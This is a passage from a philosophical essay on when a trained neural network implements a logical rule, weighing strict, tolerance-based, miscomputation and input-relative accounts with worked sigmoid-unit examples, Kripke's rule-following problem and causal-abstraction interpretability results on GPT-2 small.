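| Average distance | 0.0050 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of a distance of at least 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |

The sigmoid unit is about 150 times closer to its rule than the shapes network is to its circuit when measured by the largest distance, but the shapes network is 50 times closer when measured by the average.

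The network's good average also depends on which interventions we allow, even though the network itself stays the same. If we are allowed to intervene on the input shapes, we can set the second pair to 17 and 42. The network then has the wrong internal state in every context, so the average distance for that intervention is 1, and the definition uses the average for the worst intervention.

The strict view describes an imperfect network by writing its exceptions into the circuit. Beckers and colleagues show that, for a given grouping of variables, an exact description may not exist. Their example is a chain of three variables, each copying the one before, in which the first and third together form one high-level variable and the second forms another. The first variable affects the second, and the second affects the third, so each high-level variable depends on the other. Their models don't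 allow such loops, so no change to the high-level functions can make the description exact. An approximate description is still available, which gives the tolerance view an advantage. A strict theorist can reply that this is a bad way to group the variables, and in this example that seems right.

### From AND to OR in small steps

Closeness is not transitive, since X can be close to Y and Y close to Z while X is far from Z. A critic can therefore argue that a tolerance lets a series of small changes turn one rule into another.

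The sigmoid AND unit has weights of 10 and 10 and a bias of −15. Raising the bias to −5 gives an OR unit, with outputs of 0.0067 on (0,0), 0.9933 on (0,1) and (1,0), and almost exactly 1 on (1,1). If the bias is raised in 1,000 steps of 0.01, no step changes any output by more than 0.0025. With a tolerance of 0.01, AND is close to the first unit, each unit is close to the next, and the last unit is close to OR. If being this close always made two functions the same rule, AND and OR would be the same rule.

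A defender of the tolerance view can answer that a network has to be close to the rule itself, and closeness to another network that is close to the rule doesn't count. The first unit is within 0.01 of AND and more than 0.99 away from OR on two rows. In fact, if the tolerance is below a half and applies to the worst row of a complete truth table, no unit can implement two rules. Two different rules disagree on at least one row, where one gives 0 and the other gives 1, and no output is less than a half away from both. (An average tolerance offers no such protection, since a unit that always answers "false" is right on 1,023 of the 1,024 rows for a ten-input AND.)

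A drawback of this view is that most units on the way from AND to OR implement neither. With a tolerance of 0.01, the unit stops implementing AND when the bias rises past about −14.6 and doesn't implement OR until about −5.4. The gap resembles the forbidden zone between the voltage bands. Changing the tolerance moves these boundaries, and nothing in the unit changes sharply at either of them. This seems acceptable, since many useful distinctions have somewhat arbitrary boundaries, but it means that whether a unit implements AND depends partly on the tolerance someone chose.

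Non-transitivity is a more practical problem when researchers describe a network in stages. They might remove its smallest weights, find a circuit in the simplified network, and then summarise the circuit as a logical rule. Beckers and colleagues require their distances between states to obey the triangle inequality, which says that going from X to Z directly is never longer than going through Y. Two steps within α therefore guarantee only that the total is within 2α. Three steps, each within 0.2 on every row, could add up to 0.6, enough to put the network and the rule on opposite sides of a cut-off at 0.5. Comparing the final rule directly with the original network avoids this risk.

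The steps may not even use the same scale. Suppose a circuit fits an idealised network exactly, and the real network's activity is always within α of the idealised one. Beckers and colleagues show that the circuit then fits the real network to within kα, where k is the largest factor by which the translation into the circuit's variables magnifies a difference. In the ReLU network from the previous section, an output of 0 means "alike" and an output of 0.01 means "unlike". If those answers are 1 apart, k is at least 100. Digital hardware avoids this problem by keeping valid signals away from the boundaries. A 0.05-volt variation around a 0.5-volt input doesn't change how the input is read. This helps explain why approximation should be acceptable between a chip and its model, a question the strict view left open, since the approximation usually doesn't change the bits when the chip is working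 within its limits.

### Who sets epsilon

If any tolerance is allowed, the claim that a network implements a rule is again nearly empty. A unit whose output is always 0.5 is within 0.5 of every logical rule. Someone making the claim could also look at the network's errors first and then choose a tolerance just large enough to cover them.

The usual reply is that the tolerance depends on what the system is used for. In *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency*, Stanley-Marbell, Alaghi and colleagues (2018) survey computing systems that save energy or other resources by making "only as many errors as their users can tolerate". In one example, they replaced 5 per cent of a pedometer's sensor readings with zeros to simulate a faulty sensor, and it counted 16 steps instead of 19. They regard this as relatively close and note that small errors in a step count often don't matter. The faulty pedometer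 may still qualify as counting steps for someone who wants a rough idea of how much they walk, but an error of about 16 per cent is probably too large for a researcher measuring exactly how many steps a patient took after surgery.

On this reply, the same device can implement a rule for one user and not for another, because the two users can agree about the size of the error but disagree about whether it is acceptable. This suggests that researchers should report the error and how they measured it alongside any verdict. *Novel models of computation from novel physical substrates* (2026) also gives a relative verdict, though relative to a representation. It counts a system as performing a computation "given the representation" that links the system's states to abstract ones.

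The user doesn't have to be a person. Horsman and colleagues (2026) argue that in a control system, the controlled machinery is the controller's user. They conclude that even a centrifugal governor, the spinning device that regulates an engine's steam, computes. In the AND gate chip, the immediate user is the next gate, and its input limits determine which outputs are good enough. This seems the best case for the reply, because those limits are physical facts about the next gate and don't depend on anyone's opinion.

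Something similar could work inside a neural network. If one layer represents "true" by 0.95 on some inputs and by 1 on others, we can replace the 0.95 with 1 and see whether anything later in the network changes. If nothing does, the difference is within the later layers' tolerance. No layer follows the network's final output, so its tolerance has to come from the people or systems that rely on it. If the network has many different users, or none yet, its output may have no single tolerance.

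### Whether the engineering case carries over

The chip's specification was set before any particular use. Besides the voltage limits, Texas Instruments gives ranges for the supply voltage (2 to 6 volts), the temperature (−55 to 125°C) and how slowly an input may change (at most 500 nanoseconds at a 4.5-volt supply). A customer can rely on the output within these limits and knows that an input of 2 volts at a 4.5-volt supply has no such guarantee. A trained network usually comes with no such list, and its training distribution doesn't settle which other inputs are legitimate. The network also answers (2,0) or (0.75,0.75) just as it answers (1,1), with no sign that the input is unusual.

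Researchers could write a specification after training, such as "inputs within 0.1 of 0 or 1", and then test or prove that the network meets it. When they write it matters less than whether it is independent of the test. If they choose the tolerance bands by looking at the same examples on which they then report success, they are doing something close to the trick of listing an untrained network's activity patterns under the right answers. If they fix the bands first and test on new examples, success is evidence that the network implements the rule, at least for those kinds of input.

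Some networks can restore signals. Suppose both inputs to the sigmoid AND unit are within 0.1 of their intended values. The hardest cases are (0.9,0.9), which gives a total of 3 and an output of 0.953, and (1.1,0.1), which gives a total of −3 and an output of 0.047. An error of up to 0.1 in each input becomes an error of less than 0.05 in the output, so another unit of the same kind can use the result. The unit therefore works much like a digital gate, with bands, a forbidden zone and a margin for noise.

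The ReLU network for the two-pairs task outputs 0.01 for some "unlike" answers, so a second copy of the network that required a 1 there would receive a value much closer to 0. It also gave the wrong answer when one of its inputs was 0.99 instead of 1. Yet it satisfied the exact definition of Geiger and colleagues on clean inputs. A strict theorist could therefore rank it above a network that has slightly noisy internal values but corrects them at every layer, although an engineer would clearly prefer the second network as a component.

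Training rewards a network for its final answers, so it may or may not produce internal layers that correct small errors. Researchers can check a particular network by making small changes to the activity at one layer and measuring whether the effects shrink or grow at the next. If they shrink, the comparison with digital hardware is good for those inputs, but if they grow, a small tolerance at each layer does little to guarantee the accuracy of the whole computation. Even a network that passes this test can make a systematic mistake like the one on shapes 17 and 42, because restoring a signal only moves it towards the nearest valid value. If an earlier layer turns "different" into a clear "same", later layers will preserve the error.

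## The view that errors are failures to follow a rule the network has

If a calculator with a faulty circuit shows 2 + 2 = 5, most people would say it was adding and made a mistake. They wouldn't say, as the strict view implies, that it correctly computed some other function, and it would be odd to excuse the answer as close enough. A third view treats trained networks like the calculator. On this view, the network that classifies shape 17 followed by shape 42 as a match has the rule for "same" but fails to follow it on that pair.

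Engineers often talk this way about real faults. In *The Importance of Miscomputation*, Piccinini gives the example of a bug in the arithmetic unit of Intel's Pentium processor, which eventually led to a recall. He writes that the bug mattered because it caused "miscomputations", and that an adequate account of physical computation should make sense of that. But someone who holds this view has to explain why a system has one rule and breaks it, when we could equally describe it as perfectly following a different rule.

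### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem about people in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. Their earlier sums all fit both functions, so perhaps they should have answered 5.

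Kripke rejects the obvious reply that the person would have said 125 if anyone had asked earlier. What people would answer doesn't tell us what they ought to answer, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry gives answers that match some function other than addition, yet we say that they are adding badly.

The unit that copies its first input raises a similar problem, since its three training rows fit both AND and copying, just as the past sums fit both plus and quus. We can run the unit on the missing row, (1,0), and see that it outputs "true", but people can still dispute whether that output correctly follows the copying rule or is a failure to follow AND.

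### Whether a machine settles the matter

It may seem that a machine escapes the problem because its program says what to do in every case. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, sets out Kripke's answer from the transcript of a 1984 lecture. The lecture's target was functionalism, which in one version compares the mind to a program running on the brain. Burgess illustrates the argument with "nultiplication", a function that gives the product of two numbers if they are below some enormous number N, and zero otherwise. (He suggests a power of ten safely above the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Encryption software already multiplies numbers larger than 10^100, so N may have to be bigger, but some N is out of reach for any machine with finite memory.)

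No physical machine gives the product for every pair of numbers, because its memory is limited, it occasionally malfunctions, and it eventually breaks down. We might say that a calculator multiplies because it would always give the product without these limitations. Kripke replies that "malfunctioning" is not a physical property of an object. A machine that returns zero above N is malfunctioning if it is a multiplier, but working properly if it is a "nultiplier", which is supposed to return zero above N. We can only say that a machine malfunctions relative to the program it is supposed to implement. We can identify an ordinary calculator's program from its designers' intentions, but a machine that fell from the sky would have no designers.

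*Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner 2011) defends Kripke's argument and presents it as a circle. To know which function a machine computes, we have to idealise its behaviour by ignoring breakdowns, but to know which events are breakdowns, we have to know which function it computes. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) draws on Kripke to argue that physical properties alone cannot make a physical thing objectively follow a logical or mathematical rule.

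Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that "a very minor and natural elaboration" of the standard account of computing avoids the circle. One could try to do this by describing normal operation in physical terms that don't mention the function. For the AND gate chip, the description could require unbroken wires and a supply voltage and temperature within the manufacturer's limits. The chip then computes AND if it gives AND's outputs whenever those conditions hold. A defender of Kripke can object that engineers chose these conditions because the chip gives AND's outputs under them. That is true, but the choice still isn't trivial, because no equally simple list of voltages and temperatures would turn the chip into a multiplier.

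This reply works quite well for hardware, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the copying unit has the rule AND. When the unit runs on (1,0), the computer carries out every multiplication and addition correctly, so normal conditions hold. By this standard, the unit computes copying, and its answer is not a breakdown. For the same reason, the network's answer on shapes 17 and 42 is not a breakdown either.

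### Miscomputation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that Piccinini defines a computer as a "functional mechanism", a system of organised parts that each have a function. A part's function is what it is supposed to do, as an artificial heart is supposed to pump blood. If the mechanism malfunctions, it miscomputes.

Piccinini recognises five kinds of miscomputation. Dewhurst (2020) lists and rejects all five in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*. Whether the copying unit miscomputes depends on which kind is applied.

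| Kind of miscomputation | Does "true" on (1,0) qualify? |
|---|---|
| Relative to the designer's intentions | Yes, if the designer wanted AND |
| Relative to the designer's blueprint | Unclear, since nobody specified the weights in advance |
| Relative to what was actually built | No, since the output is what the weights determine |
| Due to incorrect programming | Perhaps, if choosing training examples is a kind of programming |
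| Due to incorrect usage | Perhaps, if the makers intended the unit only for the three training rows |

Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, offer a broader taxonomy in which malfunction is only one type of error, and they distinguish errors of functioning from errors of design, a distinction that Dewhurst traces to Alan Turing. A system makes an error of functioning when it doesn't work as built, perhaps because a component has failed, and an error of design when it works as built but not as somebody wanted. The copying unit's answer on (1,0) and the other network's answer on shapes 17 and 42 are errors of design, if they are errors at all.

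Dewhurst argues that neither design errors nor errors of functioning are miscomputations. He blames design errors on the designer, manufacturer, programmer or user, because the machine does what its structure determines. For errors of functioning, he considers an AND gate whose sensitivity to voltage changes so that it gives OR's outputs. He accepts that the gate is a faulty component but says it computes OR correctly, since computing is just responding according to physical structure. His position is close to the strict view.

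Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, keeps the idea of miscomputation by separating what a system computes from what it should compute. The system's internal structure determines what it computes, while something outside it, such as a designer's intention, its evolutionary history or its role in a larger system, determines what it should compute. The system miscomputes when the two differ.

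Tucker imagines three devices of the same kind that should each output at most 5 volts when both inputs are 0. One does so, another outputs 9 volts, and the third outputs nothing. The device that outputs 9 volts miscomputes, because it computes a function it shouldn't. The third has also malfunctioned, but it isn't miscomputing because it isn't computing at all. Tucker thinks Piccinini's account has trouble with the 9-volt device. Damage has changed what the device computes without changing its purpose, so we can't determine from its purpose what it now computes.

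Internal structure leaves some things open even on Tucker's account. Whether we call the higher or the lower voltage "1" is a convention, and swapping the labels turns an AND gate into an OR gate. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* quotes the view that relabelling does not change how the system works. On this view, the harder problem is how to group the physical states. The sigmoid AND unit had this problem too, since it matched OR when its cut-off was 0.001.

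Dewhurst suspects that Tucker might agree to use "computation" only for what a system actually does, so their disagreement may be partly about words. Neither thinks that anything inside the copying unit makes its answer on (1,0) wrong. Tucker's account seems more useful here because it lets us say that the unit computes copying and ought to compute AND. But this is still different from saying that the unit has the AND rule and breaks it. Similarly, a child who has never learned to carry gets sums wrong by the teacher's standard, but we wouldn't say that the child knows how to carry and slipped.

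### Competence and performance

To distinguish a slip from ignorance, we need evidence that the system has the rule it failed to apply. Linguists face a similar task. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, their use of it. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, and it means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. Most people get lost when they hear it, but many can work it out with time and a pencil. A linguist can therefore say that listeners know the rule for such clauses but that limited memory keeps them from applying it.

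Tucker mentions a similar idea, masking, but sets it aside along with performance errors to simplify his discussion. A vase packed in Styrofoam is still fragile, but the packing masks its fragility, so it may survive a fall.

A network can fail in a comparable way. Suppose the sigmoid AND unit sends its output, h, to a final unit, which also receives a signal d from elsewhere in the network. The final unit computes h − 0.6d and outputs "true" if the result is at least 0.5. When d is 0, the network's output matches AND on all four rows. When d is 1 and the inputs are (1,1), h is still 0.9933, but the final result is 0.3933 and the network outputs "false". Setting d back to 0 restores the correct output. One could conclude that the network has the rule AND and that d interferes with it.

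However, the network also perfectly implements a three-input rule, "the first and the second, but not d". A sensible design for that rule would compute AND first and then let d switch the answer off, as this network does. Finding h inside the network therefore doesn't show whether d is a distraction or a legitimate input. This is Buechner's circle again, because we have to know what the network is for before we can decide what counts as interference.

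Still, the distinction is partly empirical. The network with d has an internal state that correctly records whether both inputs are true. In the copying unit, the second input has a weight of zero, so no internal state depends on it and the unit has no hidden knowledge of AND. The shapes network is an intermediate case. Its internal check works for every pair except shapes 17 and 42, where it gives the wrong result, so removing interference later in the network wouldn't correct that error.

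### What could supply the standard for a trained network

A network trained to follow a logical rule has more possible sources of a standard for error than Kripke's machine, which fell from the sky. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, compares the hope of reading an AI system's goals off its physical workings with philosophers' attempts to explain in purely physical terms how one thing can represent another. Any such explanation has to allow for error.

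The designer's intention gives the clearest answer for the missing row. If the designer wanted AND, the unit's "true" on (1,0) is wrong. But the designer wanted the same thing before training, when the weights were random. If intention alone gave a network a rule, the untrained network would already have AND and would just be bad at following it. According to Tucker, Piccinini avoids this kind of result for objects in general by requiring that the object, or properly functioning members of its kind, can do what somebody intends. A rock, for example, can't run Minecraft, whatever its owner wants. The copying unit meets this requirement if its kind is two-input sigmoid units, which can compute AND with suitable weights, but not if its kind includes only units with its own weights.

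The training objective, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, doesn't show which rule is right. A common objective is the average squared difference between the outputs and the right answers. On the three training rows, this is about 0.00003 for the AND unit and 0.000045 for the copying unit. The AND unit does slightly better, but only because of the sizes of the weights. If we double the copying unit's weights and bias, its average falls to about 0.000000002, far below the AND unit's. Either rule can bring the average as close to zero as we like, and the average doesn't include the output on (1,0).

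A third possibility is the history that shaped the network. Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* counts learning from feedback, as well as natural selection, among the processes that can give a system functions. This suits trained networks, whose weights have their present values partly because earlier changes reduced error. But two descriptions of what worked can fit the same history. Philosophers often illustrate this with frogs, which snap at flies but also at small dark pellets. If nearly every small dark moving thing in the frogs' past was a fly, then "catch flies" and "catch small dark things" describe the same successful behaviour.

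In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) argues that theories based on evolutionary or learning history face a persistent tension between assigning definite contents and allowing for mistakes. If a frog's brain state means "fly", the frog is mistaken when it responds to a pellet, but its history doesn't explain why the state means that. If the state means "small dark thing", the frog made no mistake. The missing row raises the same problem. If the unit's rule is AND, its answer on (1,0) is a mistake, but the three training rows equally support the rule of copying the first input, which makes that answer correct.

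If (1,0) had come up in training, the person labelling the data would probably have marked it "false". But a reply based on this again appeals to the designer's intention, because it relies on what the labeller had in mind.

Buckner instead looks to a system's ability to detect and correct its errors in the future. Suppose the copying unit predicts whether a lamp will light, the lamp lights only when both of two switches are on, and the unit keeps learning from what the lamp does. When the switches are at (1,0) for the first time, the unit predicts light and the lamp stays dark. The unit then adjusts its weights, and after enough examples of all four rows it gives AND's answers. Nobody has to label the data, because the lamp shows whether the prediction was right.

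This standard distinguishes AND from copying, and it could apply even before (1,0) appears, since the unit is already disposed to learn from its mistakes. But the same unit would keep roughly its present weights if the lamp were wired only to the first switch. The lamp determines which answers are mistakes, so the unit's disposition to learn doesn't show that it already has the rule AND. Many trained networks also run with fixed weights, so they can't correct themselves by learning. They could still check and revise an answer during a single run, but the copying unit can't.

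### The simplest rule

The best defence of this view is that a system follows the simplest rule that fits its behaviour, and that departures from this rule are mistakes. This seems to rule out quus, which is defined as addition with an arbitrary exception. Burgess reports that Kripke considered this defence and objected that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity. Kripke also worried that any human measure would itself need interpretation, which would restart the problem. The philosopher David Lewis and his followers hold that some distinctions exist in nature independently of us, and that our words attach to those. Burgess compares this to tapping a crystal, which splits along a plane that was already there, but he doesn't find the view believable.

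Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposes a formal measure for comparing interpretations of a physical system as an abstract machine. An interpretation translates the system's states into the machine's states, and the machine's inputs into interventions on the system. What would happen in the machine must correspond to what would happen in the system. Among interpretations that meet this condition, we prefer the simpler one, meaning the one with lower Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. An interpretation of a rock as a word processor would need a huge lookup table, so it would do badly.

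The length of a program depends on the programming language. *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (Millhouse, 2018) explains in a note that changing the reference machine adds at most a constant to the length of the shortest programs. That constant hardly matters for a large lookup table, but it could easily be larger than the difference in length between the programs for AND and copying. Millhouse also treats implementation as a matter of degree and weighs an interpretation's simplicity against the machine's complexity, so a complicated machine may have a longer interpretation.

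Millhouse's criterion compares interpretations of a system but doesn't by itself explain how a system could break its own rule. We can extend it by describing a network's behaviour as a short rule plus a list of exceptions. A full table of the shapes network's second check takes 10,000 bits, one for each possible pair. The rule "same" takes a line of code, and identifying one exceptional pair takes about 14 more bits. The shortest accurate description is therefore something like "same, except for 17 followed by 42". A strict theorist would call this whole description the network's rule, but it seems at least as reasonable to call "same" the rule and the exception a mistake, because "same" matches the network's output on 9,999 of the 10,000 pairs.

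This is a good argument for the shapes network, but it fails for the missing row, where copying is the simpler rule in most languages. Copying uses one input instead of two, and its unit needs only one non-zero input weight. If a network follows the simplest rule that fits its training rows, then the AND unit follows copying too, and its answer of "false" on (1,0) is a mistake, which is plainly not the result anyone wanted. If we instead choose the simplest rule that fits each unit's behaviour on all four rows, the AND unit follows AND and the copying unit follows copying, but then neither makes a mistake.

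Kripke's deviant rules are more complicated than the rules people mean, so preferring simplicity counts against them. But proxies in machine learning are often simpler than the intended rule. A network meant to judge whether one sentence contradicts another could get many training examples right by checking for the word "not". Whether training tends to produce such proxies is an empirical question. When a proxy is simpler and fits the data well, though, the proxy counts as the network's rule under a standard based on simplicity, and the intended answers count as exceptions to it.

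## The view that a network implements a rule for stated inputs and purposes

A fourth view holds that "this network implements AND" is neither true nor false until somebody says which inputs the claim covers, how to read the network's states and how much error is acceptable. "Leeds is far away" is incomplete in much the same way until we know where the speaker is. For example, a strict theorist says that the unit that copies its first input does not implement AND, because it gives the wrong answer on (1,0). Someone who will only ever use the unit on the three training rows could say that it does.

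### The full form of the claim

Written out, the claim is:

Network N implements rule R on inputs D, under map M, within ε.

D is a set of inputs, or a distribution over them if some occur more often than others. M is the alignment map, which always covers the inputs and the output, as well as the intermediate steps if R is a circuit that has them. ε is the error tolerance, together with a way of measuring the error.

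The table below applies this form to the two small units. Under M, inputs near 1 count as true, inputs near 0 count as false, and the output stays a decimal. The error is the largest distance between the output and the value of AND.

| Unit | Inputs D | Smallest ε for which the claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| AND unit | All four pairs of zeros and ones | 0.0067 |
| AND unit | Each input within 0.1 of 0 or 1 | 0.047 |
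| AND unit | Each input within 0.2 of 0 or 1 | 0.27 |
| Copying unit | (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1) | 0.0067 |
| Copying unit | All four pairs of zeros and ones | 0.9933 |

Widening D raises ε gradually for the AND unit, but for the copying unit a single extra pair raises it from almost nothing to almost 1. ε also depends on M. If M applies a cut-off at 0.5, the AND unit makes no errors on the first three sets.

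The purpose of the claim isn't part of the formula, but it guides the choice of D, M and ε. Someone who connects the unit to a noisy sensor needs D to include the readings the sensor produces. Someone who wants to edit a network needs a map that picks out parts they can change. People's interests therefore affect which claim they choose, but once D, M and ε are fixed, the claim's truth depends only on whether the unit meets the condition.

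If ε limits the largest error on D, the claim also holds for every subset of D, but if ε limits the average error, it may not. For example, the shapes network is wrong on one pair in 10,000, but its error rate is 100% on the set that contains only shape 17 followed by shape 42.

Work on physical computing already makes claims of this kind. Horsman and colleagues call an abstract description of a device faithful "for" particular changes of state, which leaves open whether it is faithful for others.

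### A law and its range

Some physical formulas are also accurate only over a limited range. The standard school formula for a pendulum's period uses its length and gravity, but leaves out how far it swings. If the pendulum swings 10 degrees to each side, the true period is about 0.2 per cent longer than the formula gives. At 90 degrees, it is about 18 per cent longer. The formula is still useful for clocks, whose pendulums swing through small angles, and people can use it without deciding whether pendulums "really" obey it.

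Physicists also have a fuller equation for the pendulum, which shows where the simple formula fails and by how much. Similarly, we can calculate every number in the table above from the sigmoid unit's weights. For a large network, it is usually too hard to work out from the weights where a simple description will fail, so researchers must rely mostly on tests.

*Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015) calls a theory "valid" if it works in every case for which people have both defined and tested it, and "good" if we can also be confident about cases outside that range. A description of a network that fits every tested input is valid in this sense, but it may not be good.

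### Why implementation may explain little

Geiger and colleagues separate implementing a computation from explaining behaviour by it. They are inclined to accept their definition of implementation even when it allows every translation and so becomes trivial. They argue that each such translation gives real control, because every change to the algorithm has a matching change to the network that produces the predicted result. When people feel that a network doesn't "really" use an algorithm, Geiger and colleagues think those people are judging the algorithm to be a poor explanation of the network's behaviour.

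If we only wanted to understand one network's behaviour on a precise list of inputs at one time, it would be hard to see what more we could ask for. But researchers almost always want more. They see a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to predict the rest. They may also want to know how it will respond to further training. If someone adds (1,0) to the training set, the AND unit will barely change, while the copying unit will have to change a lot, although the two were equally accurate before. Most tasks are also open-ended. For example, nobody can list every problem that counts as judging whether two things are the same.

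Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can do the two-pairs task when one pair is shapes and the other is faces. Suppose we explain the child's success by the three-step circuit, which checks each pair and then compares the results. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect success when arrows replace the faces, because the arrows are just new values for the same inputs and the rest of the circuit can stay the same. If the child fails, we would conclude that the original test didn't measure the general ability, and that the internal state we called "same" represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

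The same thing can happen to a variable that researchers find inside a network. They typically search a layer for directions along which swapping activity gives the predicted results on a sample of inputs. Geiger and colleagues ask what follows if the variable exists only on that sample, and they note that more powerful search methods can overfit more easily. On the copying unit's three training rows, for example, the weighted sum is positive exactly when both inputs are true, so we could label it "both inputs are true". But the sum is also positive on (1,0), where the label is wrong.

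They suggest that an algorithm is more likely to predict a network's new behaviour if the network encodes the algorithm's variables in a form natural to how it works. To succeed on the arrows, the network has to convert them into the same internal "same" or "different" that it uses for faces. A map that researchers contrived to fit the faces gives no reason to expect the network to do this.

### What it takes to have a capability

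Claims about what AI models can do raise a similar problem. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that such a claim needs a set of test questions, a standard for success, background conditions such as how the question is worded for the model, and a threshold for reliability. The threshold depends on the capability, and they note that even one success at producing hate speech may be a concern. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) combines most of these requirements in a single formula. A capability is present if the average score over stated distributions of questions and prompts is significantly above a baseline and remains so after minor rewording.

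Harding and Sharadin think that reliable success is still not enough. They imagine Kevin, who correctly sorts a collection of vases into genuine Ming dynasty pieces and forgeries. He may have memorised the labels of these particular vases. Or he may be sorting them by condition, and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. In either case, his perfect score is not evidence that he can detect forgeries in general.

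On this view, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. One way to check the explanation is to change the input. The output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant does. For example, suppose a prompt tells a language model to answer 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly answers 57. But if it still answers 57 when we change 23 to 24, it wasn't adding.

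This test also depends on D. When Harding and Sharadin consider whether a model is suited to a particular use, they allow only changes that could occur in that use. Kevin can do his job well if the auctioneer shows him only vases he has already seen, although he lacks the general ability. The copying unit is in the same position wherever (1,0) never occurs. Switching between its three training rows cannot reveal that it is copying instead of computing AND. It can therefore give AND's answers in that setting, but saying without qualification that it can compute AND would be misleading.

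### Different models for different inputs

If claims about a network hold only for stated inputs, describing one network may require several claims. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tested this idea in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They were dissatisfied with partial scores because a causal model that correctly predicts the results of, for example, 70 per cent of swaps could be mostly right or completely misleading.

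They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to evaluate logical expressions of the form

OP1(OP2(X) B OP3(Y))

X and Y are each true or false, B is AND or OR, and each OP either negates what follows it or leaves it unchanged. The trained network got all 64 possible expressions right, but there is more than one way to do the task. One way to evaluate "not (not X and Y)" is to work out "not X", combine it with Y, and negate the result. Another is to use De Morgan's laws to rewrite the expression as "X or not Y" and evaluate that.

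Pîslar and colleagues turned these methods into simple causal models, each with one intermediate variable. In one model, the network stores X as given. In another, it stores X after applying OP2, and in a third, X after applying both OP2 and OP1, as the De Morgan method requires. They also had a "trivial" model whose variable is just the final answer, so it is always accurate but gives no information about how the network reached that answer.

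For each causal model, the researchers searched for a 256-dimensional part of the network's activity that behaved like the model's variable, focusing on layer 10, where the models' scores began to differ. For each pair of expressions, they swapped this activity in both directions and recorded whether the output matched the prediction. They then set a required accuracy and assigned expressions to a model one at a time, starting with those that did best in the swaps, as long as the model met that accuracy. A combined model assigns some expressions to one causal model, some to another, and the rest to the trivial model. The "strength" of a hypothesis is the share of expressions that it doesn't assign to the trivial model.

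| Causal models | Strength at 100% accuracy | Strength at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The single models in these comparisons | 50% or less | 100% |
| X as given, combined with X after OP2 | 75% | 100% |
| OP2 itself, combined with X after OP2 and OP1 | 88% | 100% |

No single model in these comparisons was perfectly accurate on more than half of the 64 expressions, while the best combination in the table covered about 56. Researchers have to either accept more errors from one model that covers every expression or avoid errors by leaving some expressions unexplained. In the full form, this is a trade-off between D and ε.

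The 80 per cent column is weak evidence for any one model, because a swap with no effect on the network would still score about 75 per cent. In about half of all swaps, the two expressions have the same value for the variable, so the model predicts no change. In half of the others, the rest of the expression determines the answer, as when the other side of an AND is false. The predicted answer therefore changes in only about a quarter of swaps. This helps explain why rival models all reached 80 per cent on the full set, and we can't use this score to decide which of them is right.

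A second task gave similar results. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. The first four layers kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 only the total remained. In the layers between, no single account of which numbers the network had already added was fully accurate. At layer 7, combined accounts covered more inputs than single ones when the required accuracy was 90 per cent or more, but had no advantage at 80 per cent.

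These results show that one description can be exact for some inputs and wrong for others, even when every output is correct. They are weaker evidence about how the network would treat new inputs, because the procedure chose each model's inputs after seeing which swaps worked. It returned a list of those inputs, which doesn't show which model a new input belongs to. A condition on the input could show this. In an invented example from Pîslar and colleagues, the network adds in a different order depending on whether the first number is at most 3, from 4 to 6, or above 6.

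A single behaviour in a larger language model may also need several descriptions. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how models retrieve information from prompts such as "Ann has the pen and Bob has the cup". The prevailing explanation was that a model asked what Bob has would use Bob's position in the second pair to retrieve the object from that pair. The paper adds two alternatives. The model might locate the pair by matching the name "Bob", or it might use a pointer directly to "cup". All three methods give the right answer here, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

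### Lookup tables

A critic can object that this view makes implementation too easy. A device could store the right answers to the two-pairs task for all 16 combinations of zeros and ones, use its four inputs as an address, and output the answer stored there. It would make no errors on those inputs, so on this view it would implement the rule for them. The same is true of any lookup table that stores the correct answers for a rule, whatever the rule is.

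The three-step circuit is a constructive abstraction of the device, even though the device never checks whether a pair match. Let the first two digits of the address stand for the first check, which we read as "same" if they are equal, and let the last two stand for the second check in the same way. If we replace the first two digits with those from another input, the device goes to a different entry. All the entries are correct, so the output is what the circuit predicts, and the same is true for every other swap. This map is not strange, because Geiger and colleagues read the two checks in their ReLU network by the same test of equality. In the lookup table, though, all the comparing takes place in the map.

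Proxies cause a similar difficulty. On the three training rows, the AND unit and the copying unit each implement both AND and copying within 0.0067. Both descriptions can be true because the two rules are the same function on those rows. But a claim limited to those rows doesn't establish whether a network has learned AND or a proxy.

Defenders of the view can reply that a description must predict behaviour beyond D to explain anything. The lookup table has no entry for arrows, so calling it a three-step circuit gives no useful prediction about them. A single run of the copying unit on (1,0) shows that copying describes it better than AND does.

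This reply doesn't count against every lookup table. Harding and Sharadin accept that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say he could detect forgeries. Similarly, a four-entry table covers every case of AND, and some programmable chips use small tables like this as logic gates. The objection matters only when the rule covers more cases than the table, as it does for addition or for "same" applied to new objects.

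### Whether this is the strict view again

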